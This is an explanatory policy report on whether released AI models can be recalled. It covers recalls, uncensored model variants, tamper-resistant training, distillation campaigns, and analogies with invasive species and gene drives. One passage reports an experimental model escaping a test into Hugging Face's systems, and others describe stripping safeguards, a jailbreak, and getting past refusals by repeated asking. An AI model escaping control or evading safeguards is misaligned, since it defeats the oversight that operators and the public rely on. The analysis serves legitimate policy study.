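Some developers have also given up the right to revoke their licences. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permission permanently and irrevocably, so it could not withdraw permission even from a user it had identified. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, since a computer produces them. A developer that relied on takedown notices might therefore lose if someone contested one.

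A market ban applies to companies that sell products and public bodies that buy them. The United States has barred some official purchases of Chinese models but has not banned the models generally. Zhou reports that, as of October 2026, the US government had not put their developers on the Entity List, despite rumours that it would. The list restricts what Americans may supply to foreign organisations, so adding a developer might slow its next model by cutting off chips but would not affect the models it has already published.

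Bans can also hurt defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A general ban would take that option away from law-abiding American companies but not from hackers.

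Lawsuits work best against people who offer a model to the public. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued to close a group of websites that create fake nude images. Dozens of such services exist, many built on open image generators, and customers can pay by credit card. Closing a site or blocking its payments takes the tool away from anyone who can't run a model at home, which is probably most of its customers. A court could also make the developer pay for harm. That would not change copies already in circulation, but it might persuade developers to test the next model more carefully.

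Companies that build software around a model can restrict what the model can do. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge quoted by Hall, thinks much of the danger lies in this software, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that reads files and runs code. A firm can give its agent few permissions and run it in an isolated environment. This protects well against accidents, but anyone who wants a dangerous agent can write the software themselves.

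### An EU recall of copies already held

If the European Commission asked for a recall under the EU AI Act, the developer of an open-weight model could delete the model's download page, write to the companies it knows are using the model and publish a warning. These steps might count as a recall even if they disabled no copies, because the Act defines a recall by its aim.

The request would have more effect on companies that have built products on the model. Article 79 of the Act lets national authorities order businesses to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. Together, the Commission and the national authorities might get a faulty model removed from many commercial products in Europe. They could do little about hobbyists, criminals or anyone outside the EU.

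The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use their models. Özcan and colleagues explain that it does so because open models are so difficult to monitor after release.

Whether these measures would be enough depends on who causes the harm. In the hypothetical example from the section on proof, a recall had to cut the loss from 60 to below 20. Suppose the model makes false accusations, as Gemma did, and all the harm comes through commercial products. If nine in ten of those products dropped the model, the loss would fall to about 6. But if criminals cause the harm, the loss would stay close to 60, because the businesses that comply are not causing it.

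### Versions without safeguards

Hugging Face hosts thousands of modified models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, usually under the label "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss that appeared within months of its release, according to Özcan and colleagues. In LibreAGI's catalogue, 23 of the 33 entries no longer refuse requests.

Thirty of those 33 entries belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which is also the most popular source of ordinary models. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, attributes half of the language-model downloads it tracked on Hugging Face to Qwen and reports that Meta's share fell from 30% to 5%. Download counts measure use only roughly, but that imprecision can't explain a fall as large as Meta's.

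Several thousand models out of three million is only a few in every thousand, but the proportion doesn't matter much because anyone can download the same one. The count also leaves out private versions. Many users have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face did when it needed help with malicious code. The developer of an open model should therefore assume that anyone who wants a version without safeguards will have one soon after release.

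Other people weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Training a model further on harmless material, such as a company's own documents, can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests, and standard tests often miss the change. Some of the many thousands of adapted Qwen and Llama models may have weaker safeguards than the people who adapted them realise.

### Safeguards meant to survive publication

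If developers can't reach the copies, they can try to publish a model that is hard to misuse in the first place. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, which fall into five areas:

| Area | Open problems | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 3 | Filters miss things, work unevenly across languages and discard useful text; a model may also piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless material |
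| Training that resists tampering | 3 | Other researchers usually undo the defences quickly |
| Testing modified versions | 4 | Nobody has a standard method, and there are thousands of models to test |
| Giving partial access before publication | 3 | Keeping part of a model private slows it down, and running an encrypted model is practical only at tiny sizes |
| Tracing models after publication | 3 | Ordinary modifications can erase watermarks, the hidden marks that identify a model |

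The most encouraging results come from filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they later trained the models on the missing material, the protection lasted through as many as 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. This was more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

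A model can use information it hasn't learned if someone supplies it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a document containing the answer to a dangerous question, the model could use it. A person with the weights could connect the model to a search engine, so the defence is weakest where the dangerous information is already online. It's unclear how much the missing knowledge would limit the model's ability to search. Human experts search better than beginners because they know what to look for, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large ones.

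Ten thousand training steps may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds. An attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main barrier may be collecting the right training material. Filtering training data doesn't always work, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. Removing an entire scientific field seems to last longer than removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Even that may not help much with hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it.

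In tamper-resistant training, the developer first trains the model normally, then trains it further so that later attempts to restore a harmful ability work badly. Researchers who design these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack them, the best defences last for several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough effort, so the most a developer can do is make that harder, though this would still stop many casual users.

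Developers report little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most popular open model from each of ten leading organisations in 2025. Six reports mentioned filtering training data for safety, most of them briefly. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, described testing a deliberately modified version of its model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they reported. But developers pay for these safeguards while most of the benefit goes to other people, so limited use isn't surprising.

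### Hosts as a point of control

Defenders of open release can reply that publishing a large model's weights doesn't let everyone use it, because few people own a computer that can run it and the rest need a hosting provider, which can refuse them.

A model's size largely determines how much memory it needs. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up around 500 gigabytes. That is more than the reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed eight specialised chips.

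Many people use open models through hosts. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. OpenRouter's figures don't include use on people's own machines. But if hosts agreed to drop a model, many of its users would have to switch to a different one.

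To refuse a model, hosts would first have to know they were running it. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and any customer can rename a file. A company that offers a model as a service can examine it, but one that rents out bare machines doesn't usually look at what its customers do with them. A model that American companies refuse may also still be available from a host in another country.

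Governments are beginning to exert control through hardware. In November 2026 the United States issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules target Chinese access to American computing power, not open weights. But a government that makes hosting companies check who is renting their machines could later make them check what those machines are running.

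Hosts lose this control over time because each level of ability needs less hardware every year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and offered only through its own servers, had 175 billion parameters. By 2023, a version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat it on most tests. In August 2025, about a year after Llama 3.1 405B came out, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which does better than that model on most reasoning tests and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

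That same month the research group Epoch AI estimated that one high-end gaming chip, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Small models often do better on standard tests than in real work, so the true delay is probably longer. At that pace, hosts might control a new ability for a year or so after it appears, which would help defenders who are still repairing their systems.

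Companies that rent out computers keep more influence over large operations than small ones. Someone with a gaming computer can run one copy of a model, perhaps slowly, but an attack on thousands of businesses at once would need far more machines, and whoever rents them out might notice.

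## Distilled copies and rival models with the same abilities

Even if a government deleted every copy of a model's weights, other models might still have the same abilities. Another company may have trained its own model on the original's answers, or developed an equally capable model independently. Neither kind of model contains any of the original's weights, so an order against the original doesn't apply to it.

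### How distillation works

In distillation, engineers train one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions, keep the good answers, and adjust the student's weights until it produces similar ones. The student is usually a capable model already. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

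A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The standard distillation loss, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean made popular in 2015, is a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = α · (−log q(y)) + (1 − α) · T² · Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

q(y) is the probability that the student gives to the correct next token, y. The sum runs over every token i and is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. P(i) and Q(i) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after engineers flatten them by dividing the raw scores behind them by a number T. A higher T makes unlikely tokens count for more. The number α sets how much weight the correct answers get compared with the teacher's probabilities, and T² keeps the teacher's part from shrinking as T rises.

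Customers of a paid service usually see only the text. Some services also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but the weights and the full set of scores stay on the host's servers. A distiller therefore can't calculate the sum, so it treats the teacher's answer as correct, which leaves only −log q(y) for each token.

A distiller can still copy a model whose output probabilities are hidden, but it has to ask more questions. Suppose the teacher model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A single reply shows only one of the two answers, but about 700 of every 1,000 replies will be "yes", and a student model trained on all of them will also end up answering "yes" close to 70% of the time.

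Many hosts also hide most of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek worked around this by prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to get rewards for reinforcement learning without copying any text.

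### The scale of the copying

In that February statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

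At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what developers use for a large model's initial training. Distillation can't replace that training, but developers can use it to target particular skills, which in these campaigns were coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, along with the three companies Anthropic had already accused, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

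Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, within weeks of Fable 5's return, and DW reported that it rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. If the agencies are right, a few weeks of access was enough for the copying, and the suspension did not prevent it.

The agencies did not publish their underlying data, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 as released in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, months after DeepSeek first published R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they didn't say so.

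In November 2026, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

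### The Chinese defence

China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations within a day. Its spokesperson, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. Much of this is fair. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

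But those Chinese developers had published their weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The ministry defended the technique but did not explain the fraudulent accounts. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

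The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That suggests distillation helps. However, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the strength of Z.ai's latest model mainly to the skill of the company, which has released models in the same series since 2021.

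GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A student model that only imitates its teacher should rarely outperform it, though Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. Distillation probably saves a skilled team considerable time and money, but none of this evidence suggests that it could make an unskilled team competitive.

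### Why a recall stops at the original model

A student model's weights differ from its teacher's, and there may be many more or many fewer of them, so a site that searches for a banned teacher's file by its digital fingerprint won't find the student. The student may also belong to a company in another country, which an order to the teacher's developer does not bind. The Shanghai researchers could also train new students on their 10,750 examples without querying OpenAI's models again.

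Distillation therefore makes even a hosted release partly irreversible. In the invented example from the section on proof, a recall limited the loss from a harmful model to 6, and releasing at once was better than waiting as long as the loss stayed below 20. Suppose a rival distils the model before its host switches it off, and the copy can do a quarter of the original harm of 60. The loss is then 6 + 15 = 21, and waiting is better. The added 15 includes only harm that would not have happened without the release. If the rival was about to build an equally dangerous model by itself, waiting would not have prevented that harm.

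Distillation seems to copy abilities better than safeguards. In principle a student model could learn both, since training on a teacher model's refusals would teach it to refuse. But distillers choose the questions, and they want good code and careful reasoning, not refusals. They also can't copy the filters that a host runs alongside its model, because those aren't part of the answers.

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it has a commercial interest in that argument. Independent evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points the same way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation. On short hacking tasks, the two models did about as well as the best closed models of four or five months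 earlier, and their safeguards hardly got in the testers' way. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

The developers may have put little work into safeguards, so these results do not prove that distillation caused the weakness. They do add restrictions that they care about. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

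### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching an open model to a closed model of equal ability and counting the months between their releases. The two organisations that have published several estimates are AISI and Epoch AI, which published *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Period or publication date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
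|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis that compares public tests with private ones, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. AISI notes a bias toward overstating the lag, because its staff did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

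The lag largely determines the length of the adaptation buffer. If open models stay six or seven months behind, then by March or April 2027 anyone could download a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra was in September 2026. If the true lag is twice as long, that date moves to autumn 2027.

Releasing a model to defenders first gives them more time before attackers have the same abilities. It also delays distillation, since rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't reach. Defenders have less time if attackers can jailbreak the hosted model, because the attackers don't need to wait for an open one. Once an open model catches up, attacks may also be cheaper to run on it. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

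### The Kimi K2.7 comparison

Anthropic found that models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce both results of the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak: the list of software flaws and the code exploiting one of them. The June order did not apply to Moonshot, so anyone who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used Kimi K2.7 the same evening.

The US agencies list several Claude models among those that Moonshot distilled, so some of Kimi's skill may have come from Anthropic. But even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Kimi could have gained such a common ability in many ways, so the case is better evidence that rival models have overlapping abilities than that Moonshot copied this one.

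The comparison covers only what the jailbreak had produced. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak that unlocked all of that ability in Fable 5 would have given attackers something Kimi K2.7 could not, and the suspension would have made a real difference. Officials deciding whether to withdraw a model could start by giving the disputed task to the best models that would remain available. If those models can do it, withdrawal does not reduce the danger.

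### What a few months' lead is worth

People who want to protect the closed models' lead reply that a few months can matter a great deal, and the tests partly support them. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out. AISI also ran models against a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An open model can therefore match a closed one on short tasks and still fail to finish a long attack.

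The lead helps only if defenders can act before it ends. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. On that view, six months may be plenty of time for a large software company but very little for a hospital.

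Protecting the lead also has drawbacks. The US agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, any customer whom a developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects distilled models to lose ground as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could slow the development of new distilled models, but it would not weaken those already in use.

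Withdrawing a model can use up part of the lead. Security teams went without Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, roughly a tenth of a lead of four to seven months, and the order did not stop rival developers from working during that time.

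## Invasive species and gene drives as releases that spread on their own

Biologists have dealt with irreversible releases for much longer than AI developers have. Australia still has the cane toads that its sugar industry imported in 1935 and a rabbit virus that escaped from island trials in 1995. But Brazil eliminated an African malaria mosquito that had invaded the country, and conservation teams have cleared rats, goats and cats from hundreds of islands. Scientists working on gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, tightened their own rules before anyone had released one.

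### Cane toads

In 1935 the sugar industry in Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, wanted an animal to eat the insects damaging its cane. It imported 101 toads from Hawaii and released thousands of their offspring along the coast, according to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*. By most accounts, nobody had tested whether the toads would control the insects or how they might affect native animals.

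The toads did not control the insects, but they spread. Estimates of the area they occupy range from more than 1.2 million square kilometres, in *Choose your meals carefully*, to about a quarter of the continent, in *Cane Toads on Cowpats*. Their poison kills many of the large predators that eat them. Yellow-spotted monitors, which are large lizards, declined by more than 90% and are still rare where toads live. Lace monitors, a related species, also suffered when the toads arrived but are common in many places the toads reached long ago.

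Killing most of the toads in a pond may achieve little, because a single clutch can contain up to 40,000 eggs (*Mechanisms, costs, and carry‐over effects of cannibal‐induced developmental plasticity*). People have also started some colonies along the southern edge of the toads' range by moving toads there, by accident or on purpose (*Anthropogenically modified habitats favor bigger and bolder lizards*).

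The sugar industry could have learned a good deal by watching toads and cane pests in an enclosure before releasing any toads. The test would not have predicted the effect on every Australian lizard, but if the toads had failed to control the pests, there would have been no reason to release them.

### The rabbit virus

A trial can also release the thing it is testing. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, hoping to control the rabbits that had damaged the country's farms and wildlife since 1859. They kept the infected animals in pens on Wardang Island, about three kilometres off the coast of South Australia.

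The virus spread between pens on 23 September and had presumably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area by the next day, according to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*. It probably reached the mainland on 1 October, but the first confirmed victim there was not found until 12 October. By about then, flies may have carried the virus to two places more than 300 kilometres from the island.

Australian authorities had a plan, Operation Garter, to contain rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus if it escaped. The plan failed, according to Effler's 2015 review of Brian Cooke's book *Australia's War against Rabbits*, and the virus was established across the country within 12 months. *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports that rabbit numbers first fell by more than 90%, and that later falls averaged 67% in drier areas and 28% in wetter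 ones.

Many Australians were glad to have fewer rabbits, so the virus's permanent escape did much of the good that a planned release might have done. This supports people who warn against assuming the worst. But the virus escaped while scientists were still assessing it, and they could not have recalled it if they had then found that it also killed native animals.

The virus reached New Zealand in 1997, when a farmer allegedly smuggled it in from Australia. Other farmers reportedly blended infected animals into "rabbit smoothies" to spread the virus instead of helping the government contain it. Of these cases, this is the closest match to people re-uploading a deleted AI model, because the authorities were trying to contain something that many of the people holding it wanted to spread.

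### Brazil's mosquito and the cleared islands

In early 1930 a ship, probably French, carried malaria mosquitoes from Senegal to the port of Natal in north-eastern Brazil. *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa* recounts that the entomologist Raymond Shannon found their larvae in a pool about three weeks later and raised the alarm. Officials were busy with yellow fever and gave his warning little attention. The mosquitoes spread along the coast and then inland, and in 1938 a major malaria epidemic broke out. By then they occupied 54,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Denmark.

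Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, led a campaign against the mosquitoes from 1939 with the support of Brazil's president. It started badly because the rainy season helped the mosquitoes breed, and the service had to treat 114,000 people. But by July the service had 2,000 staff, according to *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil*. They fumigated at posts on the roads out of the infested area and guarded a ten-mile belt around it. They also killed larvae with Paris Green, an arsenic compound, and sprayed some houses. A long dry season then helped the campaign. Accounts date the elimination to between 1940 and 1942, with the later date given in *The importance of vector control*.

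In 1930 the invasion was limited to a few pools in one town, but eight years later a large workforce was needed to end it. *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa* draws the same lesson about acting early for an Asian malaria mosquito now spreading in African countries, where early reports also met with little concern.

Eradication has an even better record on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* counts 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872 to remove invasive mammals, birds and a few other animals. Among the 1,227 completed attempts with no later reinvasion, 88% succeeded. That rate slightly overstates success because it excludes islands that the animals reached again. If every excluded attempt counted as a failure, including those still under way, the rate would be 70%. Over half of all attempts targeted rats, and nearly all successful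 rat eradications used poison.

Removal worked in Brazil and on the islands for similar reasons. Each infested area was bounded by the sea or by an edge that teams could guard. Workers had a method that could reach every animal, such as spreading enough bait for every rat on an island. They also had the money to continue until the last one was dead, and few people wanted the animals back. Cane toads, by contrast, had spread over too large an area, and nobody had a poison that would kill them all and spare other wildlife.

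Whether a release can be reversed therefore depends partly on how early people act and how much they will spend. Brazil's invasive mosquito must have looked permanent in 1938, before it was eradicated. An AI developer that has given weights to ten known companies is like an island conservation team, since it can at least contact every holder. It cannot do that once the weights are public. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of release, but that was too late to stop copies from spreading.

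### How a gene drive spreads

An animal with one copy of an altered gene normally passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. Most current designs use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive cuts the ordinary version of the gene on the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all of the animal's eggs or sperm then carry the drive.

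Scientists could use a gene drive to alter a species, for example by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. They could also use one to shrink or eliminate a population by spreading a gene that makes animals infertile when they inherit it from both parents.

Suppose the copying succeeds in a fraction c of cases. A parent with one copy of the drive then passes it to (1 + c)/2 of its offspring. Let p be the drive's share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If animals mate at random, p² of them have two copies of the drive and 2p(1 − p) have one, so the drive's share in the next generation is:

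p² + 2p(1 − p) × (1 + c)/2 = p + c p(1 − p)

For an ordinary gene, c is 0 and the share stays at p. With c = 0.9 and a starting share of 1%, the drive almost takes over in nine generations, which for mosquitoes can take less than a year:

| Generation | Drive's share of gene copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 7 | 58% |
| 9 | 94.5% |

The calculation leaves out two things that slow a drive down. An animal carrying the drive may have fewer surviving offspring. The cell may also repair the cut without copying the drive, which usually leaves a mutation that stops the drive from cutting that site again. Some researchers had suggested that this resistance would keep an escaped drive from invading wild populations.

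Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, used computer models and found that resistance usually stops a drive from taking over completely but doesn't stop it from invading. A drive tends to spread at first if f(1 + c) is greater than 1, where f is the carriers' reproductive success relative to that of ordinary animals and c is the probability that the drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome. If c is 0.9, the drive can spread even when carriers are up to 47% less successful at reproducing.

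In one set of simulations, the drive copied itself successfully only half the time and reduced its carriers' reproductive success by 10%. Releasing ten animals into a population of 500 still nearly always started an invasion. With 15 released, the drive peaked at about 35% of gene copies on average. Resistant mutations caused by the drive later replaced it, and these were also a lasting change. Malaria mosquitoes have many offspring at once, so the equivalent of releasing ten animals would be releasing a few dozen mosquitoes.

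The researchers also simulated releasing the drive into one of five linked populations. It almost always spread to others, even when only one animal moved between populations every two generations on average. Their models left out much real ecology. They also did not cover drives that eliminate a population, which might die out before they reach the next one. Still, a small first release offers much less protection here than it did with GPT-2, because a few dozen mosquitoes could in time alter most of their species, while OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model could not turn into the full version.

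### Reversal drives and self-limiting drives

One proposed remedy for a harmful gene drive is a reversal drive, a second drive that cuts the first and copies itself over it. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described reversal drives as "currently theoretical". Another proposal, the immunising drive, would spread a protective change through a population before the harmful drive arrives.

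A reversal drive would not restore the original population, because the animals would still carry the reversal drive's CRISPR machinery. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* describes the result as another population replacement, which adds more synthetic genetic material to the wild. A reversal drive also could not bring back other species that had declined in the meantime. However, it would spread by itself, unlike a corrected version of an open-weight model.

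Other designs limit the spread from the start. In a daisy-chain drive, engineers divide the machinery into parts. Part C makes the cell copy part B, and B makes it copy part A, which carries the intended change. Nothing makes the cell copy C, so a carrier passes it to only half of its offspring, and natural selection gradually removes it. Once C is gone, B stops spreading, and then A does. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, compared the parts to stages of rocket fuel, since adding more of them lets the drive spread further. They warned that nobody was close to making one work in rats, let alone in possums or stoats.

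A third approach is a drive that spreads only after its carriers exceed a certain share of the population. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled several designs of this kind in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. If a few carriers strayed into a neighbouring population, they would stay below the threshold and the drive would die out there. In principle, scientists could also recall such a release by adding enough ordinary animals to push the drive back under the threshold that its designers had built in.

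A developer could try to copy these designs by releasing weights that stop working after a certain date. But whoever holds the file also controls the computer it runs on, and could probably remove the date check.

### How scientists changed the rules

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped write the first paper describing CRISPR gene drives, in 2014. It listed conservation as a possible use, such as removing invasive species. By 2017 Esvelt considered this "an embarrassing mistake", a phrase that the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene Drive Hits Speed Bump* quotes from the *New York Times*. New modelling of how easily a drive escapes had convinced Esvelt that the proposal was dangerous, before anyone had released a drive. Advocates of proof before release want dangers to be discovered this way.

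When Esvelt and Gemmell wrote, New Zealand had just announced a plan to remove all its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and gene drives were an obvious candidate for the job. They objected that a few animals could carry a self-spreading drive to countries where the same species is native or useful. They also expected people to smuggle it deliberately, as had happened with the rabbit virus. Rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year, far more than rabbits cost New Zealand, so the motive would be stronger.

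Esvelt and Gemmell proposed that scientists build self-spreading drives only against true plagues such as malaria, and only where all the affected countries could realistically agree to a release. Requiring agreement also addresses the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic country could no longer decide alone. They admitted that they might be wrong, since the public might applaud an unauthorised release and Eurasia might do well without its rats. But they urged caution partly because they feared that a scandal could delay drives against malaria by a decade or more, and that millions of people could die as a result.

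In 2016, the National Academies set out five phases for gene-drive research: preparation, laboratory work, confined field tests, staged releases into the open environment, and monitoring. Researchers would set measurable goals beforehand and move to the next phase only after meeting them. They would also study ways to reduce harm from an unintended release, including reversal drives, while the animals were still in the laboratory. The Academies judged that gene-drive organisms were not yet ready for release.

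The Academies suggested running confined field tests at sites such as islands, where staff could stop a trial with traps or insecticide. Noble and colleagues warned that a drive might cross borders even from islands that seemed isolated. Esvelt told Zimmer (2017) that a field trial has to stay in one area and that, judging from the models, a self-spreading drive probably would not. The Academies' testing phases resemble the levels of access for AI models, but the first outdoor test of a self-spreading drive may already be a permanent release.

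A mosquito release in Burkina Faso in 2025 tested how a government can stop such a release. On 11 August, the international research project Target Malaria released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. These males produce almost only sons, but they carried no gene drive, so the trait would not spread itself through the wild population. According to Target Malaria (2025), two national agencies, an ethics committee and the villages involved had all agreed to the release.

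A week later the authorities halted the project, and on 22 August the government ended all of Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria says the authorities requested the halt and its partners complied. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, reports that police raided the research institute and searched staff members' pockets for mosquitoes. Scientists killed the laboratory colony, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

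Burkina Faso could withdraw its permission because the mosquitoes had no drive and officials knew where the team had released them. If the 16,000 mosquitoes had carried a self-spreading drive, there would have been hundreds of times more of them than Noble and colleagues' models suggest a drive needs to spread, and a halt after a week might have come too late. The halt also shows a weakness of approval in steps. A government can withdraw approval whatever the test results, so a developer might be tempted to prefer a release that no government can stop.

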